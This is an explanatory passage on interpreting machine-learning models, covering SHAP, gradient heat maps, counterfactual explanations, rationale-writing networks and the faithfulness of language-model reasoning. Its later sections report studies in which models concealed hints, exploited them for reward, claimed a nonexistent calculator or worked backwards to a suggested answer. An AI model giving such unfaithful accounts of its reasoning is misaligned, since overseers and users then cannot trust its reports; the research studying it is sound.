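In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint profit among the players who earned it. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the resulting rise in profit. Because that rise can depend on who has already joined, each player's share is the average over every possible order. Several researchers had already applied the idea to learned models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought their methods together with LIME and others under the name SHAP.

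In the loan example the "players" are the two adverse factors, and they divide the fall from 80 to 20. There are two orders:

| Order | Low income | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then late payment | 80 to 70: −10 | 70 to 20: −50 |
| Late payment first, then income | 60 to 20: −40 | 80 to 60: −20 |
| Average | −25 | −35 |

The general formula for feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

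where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not contain i. f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution should have. First, the numbers should add up exactly to the output, as they do in 80 − 25 − 35 = 20 but not in the LIME-style sums above. Second, a feature that is absent from the case should get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number should not fall. Using results from game theory, they prove that only Shapley's way of dividing an output into a starting value plus one number per feature has all three properties.

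The theorem is correct, but it only determines which numbers to use once someone has decided to give each feature a single number. It doesn't show that single numbers describe the model well. In the loan example, low income lowers the score by 10 or 40 points, depending on the late payment, and never by 25. An applicant who read −25 as advice would conclude that a normal income would raise her score to only 45 and she would still be refused. In fact it would raise her score to 60, and she would get the loan.

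Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP by describing a sickness score to 30 online workers. The score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They asked the workers to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Shapley's method gives each symptom 1, and the workers' answers matched SHAP much more closely than LIME. This is evidence that SHAP's explanations are plausible to people who already know the whole rule. A doctor who saw only "cough: +1" would not learn that a cough lowers the score by 3 in a patient with a fever.

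SHAP is also more closely related to LIME than the two stories suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that one can compute Shapley values by fitting a LIME-style weighted sum, provided that one replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features present in the copy and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. For the copy with every feature and the copy with none, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so the sum has to match both exactly. The loan surrogate must then pass through 80 and 20, and the best fit to the two remaining cases gives −25 and −35 again. Equal weights gave the same two numbers earlier, but with three or more features they generally do not.

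The work needed for an exact calculation grows very fast, because M features form 2^M groups, or about 70 trillion for the 46 features of Caruana's pneumonia model. Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, therefore samples the groups. *TRACE* describes TreeSHAP, a faster method for models made of decision trees, as exact. TreeSHAP probably helps to explain SHAP's popularity in finance. Gradient boosting, which usually adds up many small trees, was by far the most common type of model in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, with 32 per cent of all uses.

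It is harder to define what it means for a feature to be unknown. The model needs some value for the applicant's income even when the calculation is supposed to leave it out. SHAP averages the model's outputs over the incomes of other people, so the starting value is the average score of a background group. The example began at 80 because it compared her with people who had clean records. Suppose the bank instead compares her with customers who have low incomes and have never paid late. They score 70, and her income doesn't distinguish her from them, so her Shapley values become 0 for income and −50 for the late payment. Both sets of numbers are correct for the same model and the same applicant. A bank could therefore keep income out of the explanation by choosing a different comparison group, without saying anything false.

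Even with the background group fixed, someone must choose how to handle correlated features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging the model's output over people who resemble the applicant in the features already known. This is difficult, so common approximations treat the features as independent and fill the gaps with values from anyone in the group. The model may then score unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. The original definition avoids this but can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores. For example, a postcode might get a negative value only because it is correlated with low income.

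### Gradient heat maps

Trying out combinations is slow for a photograph with hundreds of thousands of pixels, but there is a faster method for anyone with access to the network's weights. The calculus used to adjust the weights in training also shows how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the score for, say, "dog". This slope is the gradient, and colouring each pixel by its size produces a heat map. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) traces the method from plain slopes in 2014 to slopes multiplied by the input in 2016 and integrated gradients in 2017. Plain slopes describe only tiny changes and are close to zero when the network is very confident, even for pixels that matter a lot. Integrated gradients deals with this by moving in small steps from a reference, such as a black image, to the actual image and averaging the slopes along the way. For pixel j the result is (xj − x′j) · ∫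 ∂f/∂xj dα, taken along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′) from the reference x′ to the image x as α goes from 0 to 1. The results for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score. For the loan formula, plain slopes at the applicant are −40 and −50, while integrated gradients from a clean record gives −25 and −35. A person again has to choose the reference, and a black image is an odd choice for a network that has to recognize black dogs.

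### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that a person who has been refused may want to understand the decision, contest it, or know what to change to get a different result next time, and that none of these requires an account of the model's internal logic. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states that the model gave score p because certain variables had the values v, and that it would have given score p′ if those variables had had the values v′ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change from v to v′ is as small as possible.

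The calculation turns training around. The computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case, looking for the altered case x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real case and the altered one. The computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from different random points can turn up several counterfactuals, which is an advantage, since there is often more than one way to a loan.

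The refused applicant has two counterfactuals. With a normal income and the late payment she would score 60, and with a low income and no late payment she would score 70. Either change would get her the loan, so she doesn't need both. The extra 30 points don't matter here, because a counterfactual doesn't divide points among the inputs. But the bank can easily tell her too little. If it mentions only the late payment, which she cannot undo, she may give up, although a higher income would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason.

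Which one comes out as the smallest change depends on the distance. How many pounds of income are as far as one late payment? Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up

|xk − x′k| / MADk

over all features k, where MADk, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median in that feature. A change of £1,000 then counts for little if incomes vary widely. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read. But the formula breaks down for a yes-or-no feature that most people share. If more than half of all applicants have no late payment, the MAD is zero, and the bank has to decide for itself how large a change a late payment is. By doing so it also decides whether the applicant hears about her income first or about the payment.

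Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small network with 941 weights that predicted the first-year grades of American law students. Its inputs were a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance test score, and the data were known to make models biased against black students. The researchers asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28, the method using plain squared distance changed race to −0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1 for race, it gave a white student with a test score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, above the usual American maximum of 4. With the MAD distance, it gave a white student with the original grade average and a test score of 33.5, the only one of the three results that describes a possible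 person.

These results also show how far counterfactuals can help detect discrimination. The change of race is evidence that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students in the same test did not change race, but the network may still have used race in their predictions, because a counterfactual lists only some of the features that a decision depended on. Wachter and colleagues concluded that statistics on many decisions detect bias better than explanations of single ones.

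It is often impossible to change one feature and leave "everything else unchanged". To earn £45,000 the applicant may have to change jobs, which may lower her score if the model also counts years with the same employer. Wachter and colleagues left such connections out on purpose, because an accurate model of how the features affect one another is hard to build and hard to explain to customers. Images are a further problem, because searching for the smallest change that alters a network's answer is also how people attack image networks, and the resulting picture often looks the same to a human. Telling someone that a photograph would have been classified as a wolf if 3,000 pixels had been imperceptibly lighter explains nothing, and Wachter and colleagues did not think the method was ready for images.

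### What the applicant learns

By now the refused applicant could have received any of these explanations:

| Method and setting | Low income | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, all cases weighted equally | −25 | −35 |
| Surrogate, near cases weighted more | −30 | −40 |
| Shapley values, compared with clean records | −25 | −35 |
| Shapley values, compared with low earners who pay on time | 0 | −50 |
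| Counterfactuals | Without it: 60, approved | Without it: 70, approved |

The explanations are all accurate, but they answer different questions. A surrogate summarizes how the score varies among cases like hers, Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and that of a chosen comparison group, and the counterfactuals show what would have got her the loan. If she wants to reapply, only the counterfactuals are safe to act on. An attribution such as "Income: −30" therefore means little to anyone who does not know which cases the software compared and how it weighted them, and few customers would know to ask.

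Now suppose the late payment was not hers, and the bank's data supplier had confused her with another customer of the same name. The model still gives her 20, and every number in the table stays the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals describe what a system believes, which "need not reflect reality", and the same is true of attributions. She can learn from an explanation that the late payment mattered, which is very useful because she then knows which entry to check. She still needs her payment records to find out whether the entry is true, and somebody with the authority to change the file to get it corrected.

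### How widely people use these methods

These methods were routine by 2025 and 2026. Among the 118 financial firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81 per cent of those using AI had some method of explaining it, with 72 per cent ranking features by importance and 64 per cent using SHAP. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 75 per cent to 86 per cent in the survey's next edition, so the number using these methods has probably grown. The survey counts a firm that uses SHAP anywhere, so its figures don't show how many customers have ever seen an explanation.

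Of 15 language technology specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) counted 56 scientific papers in which researchers had used explainable AI to form new hypotheses, 39 of which used SHAP. That share is probably too high, because the search terms included "SHAP" but no rival method. ClickHouse's *shap* page, which tracks downloads of the free software, showed 7.5 million in one month in spring 2025. Automated systems download the package repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller, but the software is clearly in regular use. Its developers released version 0.51.0 in March 2026.

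Researchers have meanwhile turned to other subjects. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Only 18 per cent dealt with feature attribution or heat maps, while 31 per cent dealt with explanations in terms of concepts that a network has learned. But feature attribution was common in the projects they asked about in a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. In a recent project, 70.6 per cent had used it, with 16 different techniques among them. About half had chosen their method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29.4 per cent because rigorous research supported it. Unclear parameter choices had caused trouble for 26.5 per cent; these are the kind of setting that changed the figure for the applicant's income from −25 to −30.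 The sample is small, and people who like these methods were probably more willing to answer. Even so, nearly a quarter of respondents had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were.

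## Networks trained to write reasons for a decision

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups trained neural networks to give a reason for a decision, called a rationale, either as a sentence or as a few words copied from the input. A rationale is easier to read than a numerical score such as "income: −25", but not necessarily more faithful to how the model decided. In most of these systems, a separate network learned what a person would say about a decision the model had already made. Far fewer systems made the decision depend on the stated reason.

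### Sentences about birds

The Berkeley team in DARPA's programme built on a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and writes a sentence to justify the answer. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) give the example of a bird labelled a Kentucky warbler "because this is a yellow bird with a black cheek patch". They deliberately left out descriptions of what happens inside the classifier, such as "filter 2 has a high activation", because these would not help a birdwatcher.

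The training data were 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 North American species, and each photograph had five sentences describing the bird. The people who wrote the sentences had not been asked why the bird belonged to its species. A classifier that was about 84 per cent accurate supplied a numerical summary of each photograph. A separate network received this summary and the predicted species and wrote a sentence one word at a time.

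Its training had two parts. It learned to predict each next word of the human sentences, and it also wrote sentences of its own, from which another network tried to name the species without seeing the picture. In simplified form, training maximized

Σ log p(next word | earlier words, image, species) + λ · p(species | generated sentence)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. "A white bird with grey wings" earns little, because it fits many species. A black bird with a bright red eye earns more, because that combination points to the bronzed cowbird.

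The network that guessed species from text was right for 59 per cent of the full system's sentences and 22 per cent of those from a simpler system, which had only the picture and was not rewarded for the network's correct guesses. This comparison is partly circular, since the full system was trained with that reward. Two experienced birdwatchers also ranked the sentences that five versions of the system wrote for 91 photographs. The full system came first with an average rank of 2.78, where ranking at random would give 3. A version that never saw the photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species came second, at 2.92.

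That second place points to the system's main weakness. The writing network receives the species as input and is rewarded for naming whatever is typical of it. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled as a painted bunting, a very colourful species, it described colours that were not in the picture. So if the classifier makes a mistake, the network may produce false evidence for it when the user most needs a warning.

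### Checking the phrases against the picture

Two years later, some of the same researchers tried to fix this. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that a network can learn to mention a common feature of a species "without even looking at the image". They kept the earlier network but had it produce 100 candidate sentences for each photograph, and added a checker to choose among them.

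The software cuts each candidate into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". A network trained on a large collection of other photographs finds the region that best fits each phrase and scores the fit. The checker combines the phrases, regions and scores into one number for the whole sentence. To train it, the researchers took true sentences and falsified them, for instance by turning a red head into a black one. The penalty for each pair was

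max(0, S(false) − S(true) + 1)

which is zero only if the true sentence beats the false one by at least a point. The system discards candidates that are unlikely as English and shows the best of the rest, with a box drawn around each feature it mentions.

Online workers then checked the sentences for 2,000 photographs. The share in which every phrase fitted the picture rose from 52 to 62 per cent, according to the paper's table; its text gives slightly lower figures. Nearly four sentences in ten still contained an error. In one, the system reported a red beak when the bird had a black beak and was holding a red fruit. The box lets a reader see how that error came about.

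The checker compares the sentence only with the photograph, not with the classifier, so the sentence can correctly mention a bird's red beak even if the classifier recognized the bird by the branch it was sitting on. The same problem affects the system's statements about why a bird is not some other species, such as that it lacks the long flat bill of a red-faced cormorant. The software produces these statements by looking for a feature of the other species that fits the photograph badly. Unlike Wachter's counterfactuals, they do not involve running the classifier again on an altered case, so there is no evidence that the bill affected its answer.

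### Putting a game player's moves into words

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, openly gave up faithfulness. They wanted a program to explain its moves as a person would, and wrote that the result "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They argued that people also make up plausible reasons when pressed, and that listeners still get some insight from them. If a program has learned by trial and error, a faithful explanation might be that the move had the highest estimated future reward, which tells a layperson very little.

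The researchers used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. Twelve people recorded themselves playing and thinking aloud, which yielded 225 remarks matched to moves. The researchers used these remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for each situation, and produced the training data with it. A network of a kind then common in machine translation took the state of the game before a move, the move and the state afterwards as input, and produced a sentence as output.

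On situations held back from training, between 69 and 80 per cent of the sentences matched the right rule of the grammar, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched 17 to 20 per cent, so the network had clearly learned which remark suits which situation. But its inputs do not include the game-playing program's own calculations, so two programs that had learned the game in different ways would get the same rationale whenever they made the same move in the same position. In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the researchers varied what the translating network received to get different styles of rationale. Because the rationales can be changed without changing the program that plays the game, they are not a report of how it decided.

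People liked these rationales, and their appeal does little harm in a game. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) considers a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached reason is the model's own. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge would act on it. Lipton had already asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". His question did not apply to the Frogger rationales, because they were not presented as accounts of the program's reasoning.

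### Reasons for a car's driving

Nvidia's engineers tried to use pictures to explain how their experimental car steered. Its network, PilotNet, turned camera images directly into steering. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) highlighted the parts of each image that produced strong activity in every image-processing layer of the network. In a test on 200 images, shifting only the highlighted parts sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background changed it far less. This is good evidence that the highlights marked what the network used to steer. In one image they fell on the grass at the roadside, the cue that Pomerleau's network had relied on in 1991. But highlights only show where the evidence is, so a passenger would still have to work out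 how it affected the car's steering.

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues wanted sentences with a similar connection to the driving. They paid online workers who knew American traffic rules to watch 77 hours of dashboard video and write down, as a driving instructor might, what the driver did and why. One wrote that the car slows down "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The workers were guessing at a human driver's reasons, but the researchers' network was to use their sentences to explain its own driving. Kim and colleagues admit that nobody can collect true explanations of what the network was doing.

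The driving network predicts acceleration and changes of course. It divides the image into 240 regions and gives each a weight αi, with all the weights adding up to 1. It then works with the weighted sum Σ αi·xi, where xi describes region i, so a region with a weight near zero has almost no influence. This mechanism is called attention. Once the driving network was trained, the researchers froze it and trained a second network to write the sentences. They compared three versions, all of which received the predicted acceleration and course:

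- With strong alignment, the writer sees the image only through the driving network's weights.
- With weak alignment, the writer computes its own weights βi, and training adds a penalty of λ · Σ αi · (log αi − log βi) for departing from the driving network's.
- With no alignment, the writer computes its own weights freely.

In one clip, the driving network gave weight to the vehicle ahead. The aligned explanation networks generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned one generated the explanation that the car was turning right. Over 250 clips, however, the difference was small. Most of the human judges accepted the explanation in 66.0 per cent of clips with weak alignment, five clips more than the 64.0 per cent with no alignment, and in 62.4 per cent with strong alignment.

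The judges decided whether a sentence suited the video, so they measured plausibility. The explanation network most closely tied to the driving network's evidence did worst on this test. Kim and colleagues suspect that the driving network also gives weight to places where, say, a stop sign might have been, and that this makes the explanations worse. If so, the explanation network scored lower because of the connection that was meant to make it faithful.

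Alignment makes both networks draw on the same part of the image, but if that part contains a red light and a braking lorry, the sentence can still name the wrong one. Kim and colleagues add that a region can have a high weight without affecting the driving. When the researchers forced the driving network to concentrate on fewer regions, the explanations came closer to the human ones, but the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s². This is a measured example of the trade-off in DARPA's chart, though only for one network and one way of making it more explainable.

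### Predicting from the extract alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, put the reason before the decision. One network, the selector, reads a text and picks out a few words. Another, the predictor, receives only those words and has to make the prediction from them. The two train together to minimize

(prediction − true rating)² + λ1 · (words selected) + λ2 · (breaks)

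where a break is any point at which the selection starts or stops. The λ1 term keeps the extract short, and the λ2 term favours whole phrases over scattered words. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. It tries out different selections, and training makes those with a low cost more likely.

The researchers used reviews from a beer website, where people rate a beer's look, smell and feel in the mouth separately. For a beer with five stars for its look, the network extracted "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In about a thousand reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. The share of extracted words that came from the right sentences was 96 per cent for look, 95 per cent for smell and 80 per cent for feel. Picking the words with the highest attention weights in an ordinary network gave 81, 88 and 65 per cent. The extracts made up 7 to 14 per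 cent of the text.

A second test involved finding similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Extracts of about a tenth of the words worked slightly better than the full text, apparently because the rest was mostly irrelevant detail. Limiting a network to short extracts therefore need not make its predictions worse.

The beer predictor sees only the extract, so it cannot have used a word that is missing from it. There is no comparable guarantee for any of the networks that write sentences. Removing the bird sentences, for example, would not change any of the classifications.

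### How an extract can become a code

The selector, however, processes the whole text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which Jaakkola co-wrote, points out that it can therefore determine the answer and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words. Suppose it selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then be right every time, and the extract is as short as possible, but it doesn't explain the decision.

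The paper also reports what looks like a real case, in reviews of a beer's appearance. The 2016 design tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the two networks could use some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 per cent for a network that read the whole review. The paper proposes adding a third network that tries to predict the rating from the words left out, and training the selector to make it fail, so that the selector has to include the informative words in its extract. In the review where it had selected "dark-brown", the selector now chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing", which describe the foam, and overall accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent.

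Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also looked for codes, by training a network to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For the 2016 design on film reviews, the network was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

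They also describe a failure that needs no code. In their invented review, the writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was "disappointed" only that it was so short. A selector could base its verdict on the word "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor would then depend on "disappointed", so the extract would be faithful in the usual technical sense, but it would omit the word that determined the verdict. A lender's system could hide the influence of an applicant's name in the same way, by passing on only the late payment.

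### Driving models that write before they steer

By 2026 many experimental driving models generated text before they planned the car's path, so the path could in principle depend on the stated reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by editing the text of four such models. They might replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the road was clear, then let the model plan its path from the edited version. To allow for the effect of rewording alone, they subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused. Reversing the meaning moved the planned path much less than blanking out the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene led to nearly identical paths,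 and the paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative".

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) tried to make a driving model's path depend on its stated choice. Usually each training scene comes with one correct path, so a model can learn the path from the scene and ignore its own text. They gave each scene several correct paths, one for each safe and legal choice among stopping, slowing, keeping speed and accelerating, so the model needed the stated choice to determine which path to produce. In a simulator, the path contradicted the stated choice 1.8 per cent of the time, whereas an earlier model, MindDrive, had contradicted itself in the great majority of frames. Zhang and colleagues note that this consistency is learned and that nothing enforces it on the road. It also covers only the manoeuvre, so a car that announces it will slow down for a cyclist will almost certainly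 slow down, but may do so for a different reason.

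## Language models explaining their own answers

The bird and driving systems of 2016 to 2018 needed a separate network to put their decisions into words. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses the same network for the answer and the explanation. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which includes many explanations written by people, such as worked sums, medical opinions and forum arguments. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model continues the conversation with the sort of reason a person might give. It can do this for any answer, including a wrong one, because nothing in the process checks the reason against the computation that produced the answer. A fluent explanation shows that the model has learned how people explain things, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful to that computation.

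Models also pick their words partly at random. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same question can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. A single explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model decides.

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model generates each word from everything written so far, so this text can influence the answer, but it may not. An explanation requested after the answer can't have influenced it, and is faithful only if the model can reconstruct what did. A user can also ask the model to report on its internal states, for instance by asking which method it used to add two numbers. Checking such a report usually requires looking inside the network.

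Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list what a chain of thought must do to count as faithful. Replacing any step with its opposite has to change the conclusion. The conclusion has to depend only on the stated steps. The text has to include every critical factor, though not every calculation inside the network. They also require the steps to be sound. This is an odd condition, as they partly concede, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its mistakes.

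In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm by adding them up to 30. If the question includes a false hint that the sum is 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the hint, though the text still looks like a calculation. The researchers also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 21.7 per cent of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main argument relied on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

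### The hint test

Usually nobody knows the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers plant one and check whether the explanation mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the explanations in these cases acknowledge the hint.

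Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one condition, they put solved examples before the real question and arranged the options so that the right answer to every example had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for whichever option they had picked.

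Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. By 2025 developers were also training "reasoning models", largely by rewarding correct results, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers used six kinds of hint on exam questions from many academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and R1's about 39 per cent. Young notes in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the unfaithful texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

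*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) found that more training of this kind raised the rates at first, but they soon levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Reasoning models still did better than ordinary ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for an ordinary DeepSeek model. They also found some evidence that reward models, programs that score a model's responses during training, make ordinary models less faithful. This may be because the scores favour explanations that people find plausible.

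### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

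| Hint | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% |

Young's rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted a wider range of statements. Chua and Evans reported 59 per cent for a model of the same name. These rates therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

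The result can depend heavily on the judge. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9 per cent, while a second procedure, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words, gave 97.3 per cent. A text that mentions the professor and then argues for the same option on other grounds passes a word search, but a judge may well decide that it hides the hint's influence. Young also asked each question only once with each hint and once without. A model whose answers varied between two options might have switched to the hinted one even without the hint, and in that case its reasoning would be right not to cite the hint.

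A rougher count, based on keywords, found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the information. They may instead have left it out because the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer and they gave short replies. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

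In practice, a model may also pick up a cue from a document or an email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the newer DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, on two-sided questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as browser history. This information appeared in the user's message or in the result of a simulated tool call, such as a lookup. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user; merely mentioning the user's views did not count.

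In all 15 models, the reasoning mentioned the influence of the user's preference less often when the model had to infer that preference from raw material, and less often when the information came through a tool rather than in a message. The text was identical in the tool and message conditions, yet the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Answers matched the user's side only about half the time, so some matches are probably coincidences with nothing to disclose. But coincidence alone would hardly produce a gap in the same direction in every model. Tests with a hint in the question may therefore overestimate how often assistants that search through a user's files disclose such influence.

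Models can also give unfaithful reasoning without a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments each time. Reasoning models also did this, though less often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model in June 2026, states that the model's reasoning about being graded is significant and "not always verbalized". Evidence of unwritten reasoning has to come partly from tools that read the network's internal activity, and in such cases there is no known right answer to check the tools against.

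### The addition example

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, such as 36 and 59. The researchers looked for patterns of activity in the model that respond to recognizable concepts, and traced which patterns set off which others. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates that something near 36 plus something near 60 is roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

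The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths. The reply was partly right, since the network does combine the 6 with the 9, but the trace showed no sign of carrying.

To test whether the table does the adding, the researchers looked at a prompt that didn't ask for a sum. The same 6-and-9 pattern was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal and had to supply the year, 1995. When they replaced it with the pattern for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This change in the prediction is much stronger evidence than the pattern merely being active.

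Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums from text by people who carry the 1, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without that guidance and developed its own method. If that's right, there is no reason to expect the model's explanation to match its method, and the same would apply to any other task that a network does differently from the way people describe it.

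The example covers one model and one very easy task. The method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so carrying could in principle happen in the part it misses. The researchers also needed hours to understand the trace of a prompt of a few dozen words. Other groups have also found unusual methods of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three other models represent numbers along a spiral and add by manipulating these spirals. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds with numbers arranged in circles. These findings make it less likely that Claude is a special case in how it adds, but they don't concern how models describe their own addition.

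Using the same tools, researchers found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it computed the root of 64 on the way, as its text indicated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace showed no calculation. In another version, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed calculation changed to fit. Since one model did all of this, it makes little sense to call a model's reasoning faithful or unfaithful in general.

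### When the model needs its written steps

A language model does only a limited amount of arithmetic before it produces the next word. For a problem with many steps that depend on one another, it may have to write down intermediate results and use them as input. The text is then part of the computation, so anyone who reads it learns something about how the model reached its answer.

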